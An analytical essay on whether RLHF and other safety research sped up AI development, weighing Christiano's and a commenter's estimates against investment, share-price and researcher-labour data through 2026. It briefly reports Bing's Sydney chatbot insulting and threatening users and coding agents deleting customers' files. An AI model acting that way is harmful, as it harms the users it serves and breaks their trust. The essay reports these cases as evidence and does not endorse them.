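Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a first step towards methods for training more powerful AI safely. Two months after ChatGPT's release, he defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) against the charge that it had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. He argued that RLHF still mattered little for revenue, that training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed RLHF once it mattered commercially.

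A commenter whom Christiano calls Oliver disagreed, estimating that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value. Oliver attributed most of this to RLHF, and argued that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only other leading developer with its own RLHF programme.

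In September 2022, Google's DeepMind described Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But one of Sparrow's developers, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's team for this kind of work on language models before moving to DeepMind, so Sparrow is weak evidence that other companies would have developed RLHF independently.

Christiano thought that ChatGPT had made such an impact because people had badly underestimated language models. He thought they would soon have found this out anyway, probably when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-4. On this view, we should ask how much investment ChatGPT brought forward, and by how long, rather than count the $10 billion as extra investment.

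Christiano also objected that, by Oliver's reasoning, the effects credited to each cause of AI investment would add up to far more than the total, since investment also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, Microsoft's willingness to pay, and the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Another commenter replied that counterfactual effects often add up to more than the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company without the other, the whole company can be credited to each of them. This is a good defence of Oliver's method, but it also means that the $10 billion can't be credited to ChatGPT alone.

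When Christiano asked for the numbers behind the estimate, Oliver guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, that about half of this could vary from year to year, and that about half of the variation depended on how well products did. On these guesses, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and $10 billion is 8% to 20% of that. Oliver found this share plausible for the most successful AI product so far.

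Christiano had not realised that Oliver was counting investment so broadly, and was probably happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%, the share of the total that $10 billion represents. Christiano also softened the objection about adding up. The squares of independent effects add together, so if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion (100 × 10² = 100²).

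The percentage depends heavily on the assumed total. Oliver's total included $100 billion to $400 billion of spending inside large companies. Another commenter worked out how many people that would employ and thought $50 billion was more realistic. With Oliver's $100 billion for start-ups, the total would then be $150 billion and ChatGPT's effect about 7%.

### From dollars to weeks

The two then estimated how much sooner artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work, would arrive. Christiano guessed that 2% to 5% more investment would bring it forward by 1 to 2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Oliver's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks.

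Much of this difference arises because Oliver expected the money to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, and so to speed up AGI three to five times as much per dollar. Applying that to Christiano's one to two weeks gives three to ten weeks. Oliver's estimate was higher still because of a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far more intense, and because the first extra investment might attract more.

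Oliver also worried about new entrants such as Google and Microsoft, which seemed less careful than the existing AGI developers, and thought that regulation would be much harder to pass if both were committed to AI. According to the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Oliver raised the estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50% when UBS published its estimate of the number of users. Applying the same increase to the delay would make it 12 to 24 weeks.

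Christiano and Oliver both made clear that their figures were guesses. They agreed fairly closely on the amount of money, so most of their disagreement was about how investment turns into progress.

### What happened next

Investment rose enormously, but some of it rose later than the reaction to ChatGPT might suggest. These approximate figures, in billions of dollars, come from the companies' accounts. Nvidia's financial year ends in January, so its figures run about a month behind the calendar year.

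| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 150 | 150 | 230 |
| Alphabet's capital expenditure | 31 | 32 | 53 |
| Nvidia's data-centre revenue | 15 | 48 | 115 |

Google's managers responded to ChatGPT within weeks, declaring a "code red" in December 2022. They announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged the company's two main AI laboratories in April. In March, Fortune (2023) reported that Google was adding AI to its office software and described companies rushing to compete. Yet Alphabet's capital expenditure barely grew in 2023. Reassigning staff and launching products was easier than building data centres, and spending also shifted from offices to computers, which the total doesn't show.

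Nvidia's sales responded much faster. Its data-centre revenue rose by more than $30 billion in a year, so ChatGPT would account for Oliver's $10 billion if it caused only a third of that increase. Start-up funding also moved in the direction Oliver expected. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in generative AI grew about eightfold in 2023, to $25 billion, while private investment in AI as a whole fell by about 7%. Investors were moving money towards the kind of AI that ChatGPT had made famous, a shift that the total for all AI investment doesn't show.

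But the best-known investment of the period, Microsoft's new investment in OpenAI, is weak evidence for Oliver's view. Microsoft announced it in January 2023, and news reports put it at $10 billion. Reporters had already described advanced talks between the two companies in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT may have improved the terms for OpenAI, but Microsoft would probably have invested a large sum without it.

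Share prices give some evidence of how much ChatGPT surprised investors. *Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, 2023) compared companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could help with. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the companies with more of this work earned about 0.4 percentage points more per day than shares in those with less. This suggests that perceived usefulness changed quickly. However, the study measured the value of companies that might use AI, and a higher share price for an insurer or a software firm doesn't pay for the development of a new language model.

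GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT, which fits Christiano's expectation that people would soon have learned what language models could do anyway. The effects of the two releases are almost impossible to separate, because they were so close together and most of the growth in spending came after both. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI could have sold GPT-4 mainly to software developers, as it had done with GPT-3, and the public might have taken much longer to notice.

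If GPT-4 would have set off the same boom on its own, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by 15 weeks. If the boom at first added $50 billion a year to investment, starting 15 weeks earlier would add about $14 billion. So Oliver's figure of $10 billion could be roughly right even if Christiano was right that ChatGPT only changed the timing.

The same delay would reduce spending by far more today. The five largest builders of data centres are on course to roughly double their spending in 2026, to about $755 billion. If they were 15 weeks behind that path, they would spend about $620 billion this year, or $135 billion less. This is a good reason to measure the effect in time, as Christiano does.

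ChatGPT probably brought AGI forward by less than it brought forward the boom. Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand in 2023, so some of the extra money raised prices and lengthened waiting lists. Progress also depends on research and chip factories, which take time as well as money. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect 15 weeks later, Oliver's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks looks too high and Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks looks more plausible. Oliver's estimate becomes more plausible if ChatGPT made the boom permanently larger, for example by persuading more companies to compete. Google's reaction suggests this is possible, but Google already had powerful language models and would have had to respond to GPT-4 anyway.

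### How much credit RLHF deserves

Even if ChatGPT had a large effect, RLHF may have contributed only part of it. The commenters compared two models that OpenAI sold to developers in 2022. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate replies that people rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 using reinforcement learning with a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons that showed real but modest gains. Another commenter had found the older model unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better. OpenAI may also have changed the training data, so the differences may not come from reinforcement learning alone.

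A company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries about its worst replies as well as its average quality, so comparing averages may be the wrong test. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Oliver, relying on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, called Sydney economically unviable and took it as evidence that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough. Someone replying in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. In response to the bad behaviour, Microsoft limited the length of conversations but kept the chatbot available.

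### Safety research that improves products

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a safety project that also made AI easier to sell. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that later work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, will have the same effect. Customers, governments and the media prefer AI that behaves well, so better alignment makes AI products more attractive and speeds up development. Nielsen calls this "market-supplied safety" because companies have commercial reasons to pay for it. The concern is that this work also hastens the arrival of systems powerful enough to help people create new weapons, whether or not developers can control those systems.

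If companies would pay for such research anyway, a safety researcher who refuses to do it delays AI only until somebody else does. Suppose a new method raises AI investment by 5%, and companies would otherwise have found it six months later. The extra investment is 2.5% of one year's total, which would bring AGI forward by less than a week on Christiano's conversion. Christiano guessed that the work on RLHF and early language models had a similarly small combined effect, and that Christiano's own contribution sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over 2017 to 2020, or a few days.

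The same reasoning implies that the research had smaller benefits, and a critic in the comments argued that work other people would have done anyway is neutral at best. Christiano replied that doing it earlier is valuable because it lets researchers start sooner on harder problems, such as how to supervise AI whose work people cannot easily check. So the research does more good than harm only if the head start helps safety more than the extra investment speeds up capabilities. A few months could help a lot if researchers use them to study problems that companies would otherwise neglect, but very little if they only polish a product.

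Christiano also doubts that keeping AI less useful would delay it for long. He argues that people would underestimate AI for longer, and investment would then grow faster once they realised their mistake, cancelling most of the delay. He compares the strategy to opposing improvements to the tax system in the hope that painful taxes will turn people against taxation. His argument depends on investment catching up quickly, but chip factories and power supplies limit how fast it can.

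The risk of speeding up AI is greatest when safety research removes a serious obstacle to sales long before anyone else would have. A method that stops coding agents from deleting customers' files would probably attract more investment than a test for hidden deception. But AI companies lose customers when agents delete files, so they would soon develop such a method themselves.

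## Do investors respond to what AI earns now or to what they expect of it?

Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, spend far more on AI than they earn from it, so they must be counting on future income. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta expect more than $720 billion of capital expenditure in 2026, about three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists their plans at the end of October: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend up to $88 billion.

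Until recently the hyperscalers could pay for this investment out of their own income. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that the capital expenditure of Oracle and the same four companies was about $97 billion in 2020. In 2026 it is on course to pass $800 billion, which for the first time is more than the cash their businesses bring in. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the American build-out will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of national income a year. That is a larger share than railways, electrification or telecommunications took during their booms. The companies increasingly rent data centres, share ownership of them or borrow to build them, so more and more outsiders also have to believe in the future income.

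### A gap of nearly $1 trillion

Peck (2026) reports in *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* that two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies had spent since 2024 and what they had earned from AI. The economists expect investors to run out of patience, because much of the money goes on chips that lose their value after about five years. Peck writes that the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue every year for a decade. He can hardly mean this literally, since tripling for ten years would multiply revenue by about 59,000. Cummings expects somebody to earn trillions from AI eventually, but too late to justify what companies are spending now.

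Gartner reached a similar conclusion from a forecast. Hong (2026) reports in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself* that data centres need to bring in $8.5 trillion through 2030, but Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion. Peck reports that Goldman Sachs also found that the hyperscalers' AI revenue is below what they need to break even, although the bank is more optimistic that they will do so.

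A gap between spending and revenue doesn't by itself mean the investments are bad. Suppose every $100 of equipment brings in $30 a year for five years, or $150 in total, starting the year after a company buys it. A company that spends $100, $200 and $400 in three successive years will have spent $700 by the end of the third year and taken in $120. The gap is $580, even though every purchase will pay for itself (leaving aside electricity and other running costs). Any company whose spending grows this fast will have a large gap, whether or not AI turns out to be profitable.

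Estimates of AI revenue also vary widely. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares estimates of the 2025 AI market that range from $37 billion to almost $1.5 trillion. The lowest counts only what American businesses spent on generative AI, while the highest counts all AI spending worldwide, including hardware. Still, nobody thinks that AI already earns enough to justify $740 billion a year. Most of the construction is funded on expectations of what AI will earn, so the best evidence comes from times when those expectations fell.

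### The scares of 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed almost as well as OpenAI's best and had apparently cost very little to train. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, a loss of almost $600 billion, and the Nasdaq, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 3%. Investors feared that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought.

The hyperscalers kept building. Within two weeks Meta and Microsoft had stood by their plans, and Alphabet and Amazon had announced spending of about $75 billion and $100 billion for the year, much more than in 2024. By the autumn Amazon had raised its plan to $125 billion, and Meta had raised its own from $60–65 billion to at least $70 billion, according to Invezz's *Looking ahead to 2026*. The one sign of hesitation came in February, when analysts at the bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had given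 up leases on some American data centres, but Microsoft kept to its $80 billion budget and was soon complaining of a shortage of capacity.

Investors' reaction to DeepSeek is a poor test of what happens when AI seems less useful, because a cheaper model makes AI more useful for the money. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued at the time that people would use much more AI as it got cheaper. Investors had mainly become less sure that the profits would go to chip companies.

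The doubts of August 2025 were more directly about usefulness. OpenAI's new model, GPT-5, disappointed many users. Sam Altman said that investors were overexcited about AI. A report from a group at MIT, based on a few dozen interviews and a small survey, found that 95% of organisations had seen no return from generative AI. On 19 August Nvidia fell about 3.5% and the Nasdaq about 1.5%, but share prices recovered within weeks. When Alphabet, Amazon and Meta next announced their results, in October, all three raised their spending plans for the year.

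### Falling shares and rising plans in 2026

Share prices fell harder in 2026, but the companies kept raising their spending plans. In March the four largest hyperscalers were on track to spend $610 billion to $665 billion during the year (Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*, 2026). By June, during a slump in which Amazon and Alphabet shares lost about 5% in a day, they planned to spend up to $720 billion (Veiga, *AI stock slump raises the question if investors are just taking profits*, 2026). A month later the figure was $724 billion (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants' $724 Billion AI Bill Sparks Investor Worry*, 2026).

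| 2026 | Planned spending for the year | Share prices |
|---|---|---|
| March | $610–665 billion | |
| Late June | Up to $720 billion | Amazon and Alphabet fall about 5% in a day |
| Late July | $724 billion | Alphabet falls more than 7% in a day |
| Late October | Up to $740 billion | Alphabet falls 12.6% in a day |

Alphabet's shares fell in July even though its cloud revenue had risen 82% in a year (Nordqvist, 2026, *Alphabet and Tesla AI spending worries shake tech stocks*). Seven leading technology companies together lost $787 billion of market value in one day. In *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears*, Revell (2026) mentions uncertainty about the war with Iran as a cause alongside AI spending.

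October's fall is easier to interpret. On 28 October Alphabet reported free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion for the quarter, meaning that its capital expenditure exceeded the cash from its operations by that amount. The next day its shares had their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years ago, according to Associated Press' *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years* (2026). Shares in four out of five large American companies rose that day and interest rates fell slightly, so the bad news was about Alphabet. Amazon's shares fell 7% and Meta's 6%, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026).

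Alphabet's shares fell even though its customers were still interested in AI. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that cloud revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion, while search revenue grew 12%, less than the 15% analysts had expected. Business Standard attributes the search slowdown to Google's own AI, because people who read an AI summary seldom click on the links below it. In Gerut's article, the technology analyst Luke Lango attributes the fall in Alphabet's shares to the problem of paying for AI, not a lack of demand.

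None of the companies cut back in response. Alphabet confirmed its plan for 2026, and Gerut reports an expected $300 billion for 2027. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon each signalled that they would keep investing in data centres and chips. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, less than the $50 billion it had forecast, but it told investors that this was because suppliers had delivered capacity late, according to *У гурті інвесторів у штучний інтелект з'явилися сумніви у вартості інфраструктури* (Сизов, 2026).

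The scares may still have had an effect, since companies might have raised their plans even more without them. 阿尔法工场's *卖出AI硬件，已成为全球投资者共识* (2026) cites a hint of this from JPMorgan's private bank. In the third quarter, three large cloud companies spent less than analysts had expected, and analysts raised their forecasts for the next 12 months by the smallest amount since late 2023.

### Cuts to the forecasts

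The selling continued in November. On the 5th, an index of American chip companies fell 12.2% and the Nasdaq fell 5.5% after disappointing results from the chip designer Qualcomm. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that a week later, an investment manager told CNBC that the world might spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on data centres by 2030 instead of the $7 trillion her firm had projected.

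The most detailed forecast cuts came in December from Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company. They fell mainly on neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that buy AI chips with borrowed money and rent them out. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds' capital expenditure up to 2030 by about 40%, from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion (何, 2026, *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩*). It cut its forecast by only 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

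The companies that depend most on lenders therefore had by far the largest forecast cuts. Microsoft fits this pattern less well. It was the only one of the four largest hyperscalers with positive free cash flow, yet its forecast fell by more than Amazon's. It rents a lot of capacity from neoclouds, so their delays affect it too.

The forecast for neoclouds covers the four years from 2027, so the cut comes to about $130 billion a year. If the hyperscalers spend around $1 trillion a year over the same period, the cut lowers the two groups' combined spending by roughly 10%. We can't attribute all of it to falling confidence in AI, because Bloomberg Intelligence's reasons for the cut were high interest rates, nervous lenders, slow permits and construction delays.

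Demand for the neoclouds' chips was still strong. Thoelcke reports that CoreWeave's revenue had grown 168% in a year, that it was largely sold out through 2027, and that rents for its older chips had risen 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle was renewing expiring contracts at 20% higher prices. Yet CoreWeave's shares were down 23% for the year and Oracle's were down 34%. Some of these companies could still raise money. On the day news of the cuts hit neocloud shares, CoreWeave announced another $3 billion from the trading firm Jane Street, according to 中财网's *AI资本支出预期大幅下调 新云股集体承压* (2026).

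Even in the gloomier forecasts, spending keeps growing, but more slowly. Bloomberg Intelligence expects the combined capital expenditure of the hyperscalers and neoclouds to grow by about 40% in 2027 and by 7% to 9% in 2028. If growth stayed at 40% in 2028, spending that year would be about 30% higher than with growth of 8%. In July, the bank UBS had predicted a similar slowdown, with growth of 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, according to Read in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

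The rating agency Moody's and the research firm TrendForce were more optimistic. Moody's still expected six American cloud companies to spend more than $1 trillion on AI in 2027, according to 界面新闻's *穆迪：美国六大云服务商明年AI支出或超1万亿美元，融资风险向贷款机构转移* (2026). TrendForce, which also counts four Chinese companies, had raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

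Analysts have repeatedly underestimated AI investment. Goldman Sachs notes that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, analysts expected capital expenditure to grow by about 20%, and it grew by more than 50% both times. For 2026, they expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend close to $600 billion, according to Invezz, and the companies now plan to spend almost a quarter more than that. But analysts' forecasts could easily be too high when a boom ends.

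### Why shares fall faster than spending

A share is a claim on a company's profits far into the future, so a small change in long-run expectations can move its price a lot. In the simplest model,

share price = D ÷ (r − g)

where D is next year's payment to the shareholder, r is the return that investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect the payments to grow. With a payment of $4, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $100. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3.5%, it is worth $89. Raising the required return to 8.5% has exactly the same effect, so a fall in share prices may reflect higher interest rates and say nothing about AI.

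The same news hardly changes the value of a chip. A chip that earns $30 a year for five years is worth about $120 at a required return of 8%. Raising the required return to 8.5% reduces that value by about 1%, as does lowering the growth of the chip's earnings by half a percentage point. A company could therefore lose 11% of its market value and still have good reason to buy almost as many chips as before.

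Long commitments slow any change in construction too, though companies have some flexibility. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre. A company that loses confidence during construction may still be able to save much of the money by installing fewer chips, unless it has already ordered them.

Meta is the best recent example of investors forcing a change. In October 2022, when it was spending heavily on AI and virtual reality while its revenue was falling, it announced capital expenditure of $34 billion to $39 billion for 2023. Its shares fell by about a quarter in a day. Meta then dismissed 11,000 people, lowered its plan several times and spent $28 billion, about 23% less than the middle of the original range. Mark Zuckerberg gave way even though he controls most of the votes, so shareholders could not have removed him.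 Some of the saving came from a cheaper data centre design, but the episode still shows that a large company can cut its spending substantially within about a year. In 2026, by contrast, Meta's advertising revenue was growing by 26%.

Share prices also matter more now that the hyperscalers need outside money. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June 2026, according to Gerut. After a 12.6% fall in its share price, a company has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same sum, which is unwelcome but not prohibitive. Losing access to credit would be more serious. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Monthly figures can vary widely because a few very large deals dominate them. Сизов reports that five hyperscalers had still borrowed $326 billion in 2026, about three times as much as the year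 before.

### Why companies keep spending

Executives often say that spending too little on AI is riskier than spending too much. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said so in July 2024, when investors were already asking about returns. In September 2025 Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being too slow to build much more capable AI would be worse. A month later he told investors that a much larger investment was “very likely to be profitable”, according to Invezz. Executives have an interest in saying this, but the amounts their companies are spending suggest they believe it.

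A small chance of an enormous gain can justify spending more on AI than ordinary products are expected to earn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company considers spending $300 billion on data centres. It expects $200 billion from ordinary AI products and sees a 5% chance that far more capable AI will bring in another $4 trillion. The expected income is 200 + 0.05 × 4,000 = $400 billion, so the company builds. If ordinary products earn 10% less, expected income falls only to $380 billion, which still covers the cost. But if the chance of the big gain falls from 5% to 2%, expected income falls to $280 billion, which does not.

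A company that thinks like this resembles the planner in GATE. It might barely change its plans after a poor year for AI office assistants, but it could change them a lot if a new model were no better than the last one, even if customers were happy with both.

Rivalry raises spending further. Van Nieuwerburgh points to research by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul on how competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment, and the economist Josh Bivens attributes much of the current spending to a race to be first. Economists often describe such races with a simple model. Several companies compete for a prize worth V, and each wins a share of it equal to its share of total spending. The profit of company i, which spends xᵢ, is

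V × xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − xᵢ

If n identical companies compete for a prize worth V, and each makes the best response to the others' spending, each spends V × (n − 1) ÷ n². Two companies would together spend half the prize, and five would spend 80% of it. If the prize were $5 trillion, each of the five would spend $800 billion and make a profit of only $200 billion.

Rivalry makes spending large in this model, but spending still depends on expectations. If all five companies come to believe the prize is 10% smaller, they all spend 10% less, an elasticity of 1. Fear of falling behind can therefore explain why no company wants to cut first, but it wouldn't keep spending up if they all stopped believing in the prize. In reality, a company may not know whether its rivals share its doubts, and may keep spending until one of them cuts.

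Google also competes to protect its existing business. Search brings in about $250 billion a year, and Google could lose some of that if people get their answers from another company's chatbot. So AI can be worth building even if it brings in no new money. But this motive also depends on usefulness, because a chatbot that people stopped trusting would not threaten search.

Income from older businesses lets the hyperscalers wait for returns. Microsoft's operations brought in almost $183 billion in its latest financial year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and SpaceX all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Without borrowing, they could still pay for a great deal of AI, but not as much as they now plan, so they are more sensitive to lenders' opinions than they were in 2024.

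Governments might also pay for data centres that private lenders had given up on. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, says the industry presents unlimited expansion as necessary to build AGI before China does, and a government that accepted this argument could decide to fund it. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that the US government might guarantee loans for chips, the idea met so much criticism that the company quickly withdrew it. Governments can also restrict expansion. 何 reports that tighter control of data-centre construction, which became a political priority after the November 2026 midterm elections, contributed to the lower forecasts for Microsoft and Amazon.

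### Would pressure for profit slow research?

Investors who lose patience might keep funding AI but insist on profits sooner. Developers would then have to move people and chips from research to products. An AI system built to do AI research earns little until it works, while one that answers customers' calls earns money straight away. Developers would also have to pay for new data centres out of sales, which would take longer than raising the money from investors. Progress towards more capable AI could therefore slow even while AI was becoming more useful to customers.

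Valuations from the spring of 2025 suggest that many investors were paying for future product sales. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion, Anthropic at $61.5 billion, and Safe Superintelligence at $32 billion. OpenAI had far more users and a much better-known product than Anthropic, but was probably not five times as likely to build AGI, so its investors seem to have been hoping for another Google or Facebook. Safe Superintelligence, however, had no product and planned none until it had built AI far more capable than people, so its investors can only have been paying for expectations.

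Products and research are also harder to separate than the argument implies. AI researchers write a lot of code, so when coding agents were driving revenue growth, a developer that wanted to please its investors had good reason to improve a tool that also speeds up its research. Pressure for profit would redirect effort much more if the highest-earning product were something like a customer service agent, which does little for research.

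Some leading developers also belong to companies already making large profits. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the best models in the spring of 2025, a few months after Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported a yearly profit of $100 billion. If a slump ruined the start-ups, frontier research could continue at Google. Microsoft or Amazon might take over the staff and models of a start-up they had invested in.

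Profitable owners can be impatient too. Google has begun putting more advertisements in its AI summaries to offset slower growth in search, according to Business Standard. But such companies don't always cut long-term projects first. Meta cut costs after its shares collapsed in 2022, yet the division that makes its virtual-reality headsets lost more money in 2023 than in 2022.

Developers would still be tempted to cut research, because it costs so much. If Anthropic had spent a quarter less on research computing in the first half of 2026, its adjusted operating income would have been about $4 billion, two and a half times what it was. A developer that made such a cut alone would soon lose customers, who leave quickly when a rival has a better model. But if investors lost patience and demanded profits from every developer at once, all of them could cut research without falling behind one another.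 Pressure on the whole industry could therefore slow research much more than the same pressure on a single company.

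## Do researchers and students follow the perceived value of AI?

AI developers also need people who know how to improve the models, and some of them can respond to a change in AI's prospects much faster than others. An experienced researcher can change employer in weeks and research topic in months. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, so somebody who started university in autumn 2026 would finish one around 2036. If AI disappointed for two years, companies could lose staff almost at once, but any shortage of new graduates would come long after the slump ended.

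### Experienced researchers

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, received about 10,400 papers in 2022 and 21,600 in 2025. This growth is weak evidence of an effect from ChatGPT, because submissions had grown even faster in percentage terms before its release, from about 3,200 in 2017 to 9,500 in 2020. The number of researchers has also grown more slowly than submissions, since each researcher can now write more papers with help from AI.

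ChatGPT's effect on what researchers study is clearer. Rajiv Movva and colleagues examined almost 17,000 papers on language models and found that half of the first authors in 2023 had come from areas of computer science other than language processing. Such moves are fairly easy, because someone who has trained neural networks to recognise images already has most of the skills needed to train them on text. Some people came from outside computer science, such as Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, who was a professor of theoretical physics.

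The move from universities to companies began much earlier. According to Stanford University's AI Index, 41% of people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2011, and 71% did in 2022. They choose industry partly for the pay and partly because few universities can afford the computing power to train a large model.

Pay for the best-known AI researchers rose to extraordinary levels in 2025. That summer Sam Altman said Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed how common such offers were. The New York Times reported Meta had offered a 24-year-old researcher about $250 million over four years. At least two of Meta's new recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. Ordinary employees were also paid well, and the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's average pay in shares for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee.

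Companies bid this much because few people had experience building a leading model, and nobody could train many more within a year, however much they spent.

### How much research does extra money buy?

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, explains the problem with a simple equation. If researchers are the only input to research, then

E = N × w

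where E is spending on research, N is the number of researchers and w is their average pay. If N is fixed, a 10% increase in spending raises pay by 10% and buys no extra research. One company can still hire more people, but only by taking them from another.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used US data on scientists' pay to test how they respond to government research funding. Most research spending went on pay, and the supply of scientists hardly responded in the short run, so a significant part of any increase in funding went to raising their pay. Studies that ignored this may have overestimated the effect of research funding by 30% to 50%. Companies without government funding also had to pay their scientists more, which left them less to spend on their own research.

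During the American defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Romer cites Goolsbee's estimate that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. If spending on physicists also rose by 11%, it bought only about 4.5% more of their work (1.11 ÷ 1.062 ≈ 1.045).

The same reasoning applies to a cut in funding. Let s be the elasticity of the number of researchers with respect to their pay. Spending is the number of researchers times their pay, so the elasticity of the number of researchers with respect to spending is s ÷ (1 + s). The table shows what would happen if spending on researchers fell by 20%.

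| Elasticity of supply (s) | Change in pay | Change in number of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20% | None |
| 1 | −11% | −11% |
| 2.4 | −6% | −15% |
| 5.7 | −3% | −17% |

The last two values come from *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018), which studied American petroleum engineers between 2003 and 2013. In one survey, employment grew by 58% while pay rose by almost 25%. In another, employment grew by 200% while pay rose by over 35%. Lynn and colleagues warn that these estimates are imprecise and that a small profession can grow unusually fast. Still, the estimates suggest that a long funding cut would reduce the number of researchers almost in proportion, whereas a short one would mostly reduce pay.

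Leading AI researchers may be especially unlikely to leave the field over a pay cut. Someone who earns $10 million a year in AI and could earn $1 million elsewhere has no financial reason to leave unless that pay falls by more than 90%. A junior engineer who could earn nearly as much at a bank might leave after a much smaller cut. Employers normally find it hard to cut salaries, but AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so a loss of confidence in AI would lower pay automatically.

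Goolsbee's result may not apply as well to AI, mainly because researchers' pay is no longer the largest cost. Romer considered the objection that laboratories could spend extra money on equipment instead of people, and replied that equipment made up only 5% to 7% of research spending at universities. But Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research computing in the first half of 2026, far more than it can have paid its researchers in cash. A developer that lost a fifth of its funding would probably keep its best people and give them less computing power. Lower pay would therefore offset only a small part of the cut. Cheaper chips could offset more, especially if chip makers had been charging high prices because of a shortage.

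### Students after the dot-com crash

AI developers can recruit from outside the field while they wait for new graduates. *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists* (Bound, Braga and colleagues, 2015) reports that the number of computer scientists and software developers in the United States rose by 161% between 1990 and 2000, a period that included the internet boom of the late 1990s. Their median pay, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 18%. Companies hired new graduates, people from other technical jobs and workers from abroad. Workers from abroad made up about 30% of the increase in the late 1990s.

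The boom also attracted students. Computer science's share of American bachelor's degrees rose from about 2% in 1995 to more than 4% in 2002. By then internet companies had collapsed, and fewer new students were already choosing the subject. The figures below come mostly from the Computing Research Association's *Enrollments and Degree Production at US CS Departments Drop Further in 2006-07* (2008). All rows except the first cover only departments that award doctorates.

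| Computer science in the United States | Starting point | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| New university students planning to study it | Autumn 2000 | 70% by 2005 |
| Students newly declaring it as their main subject | Autumn 2000 | 50% by 2007 |
| All enrolled undergraduates | 2001–02 | 49% by 2006–07 |
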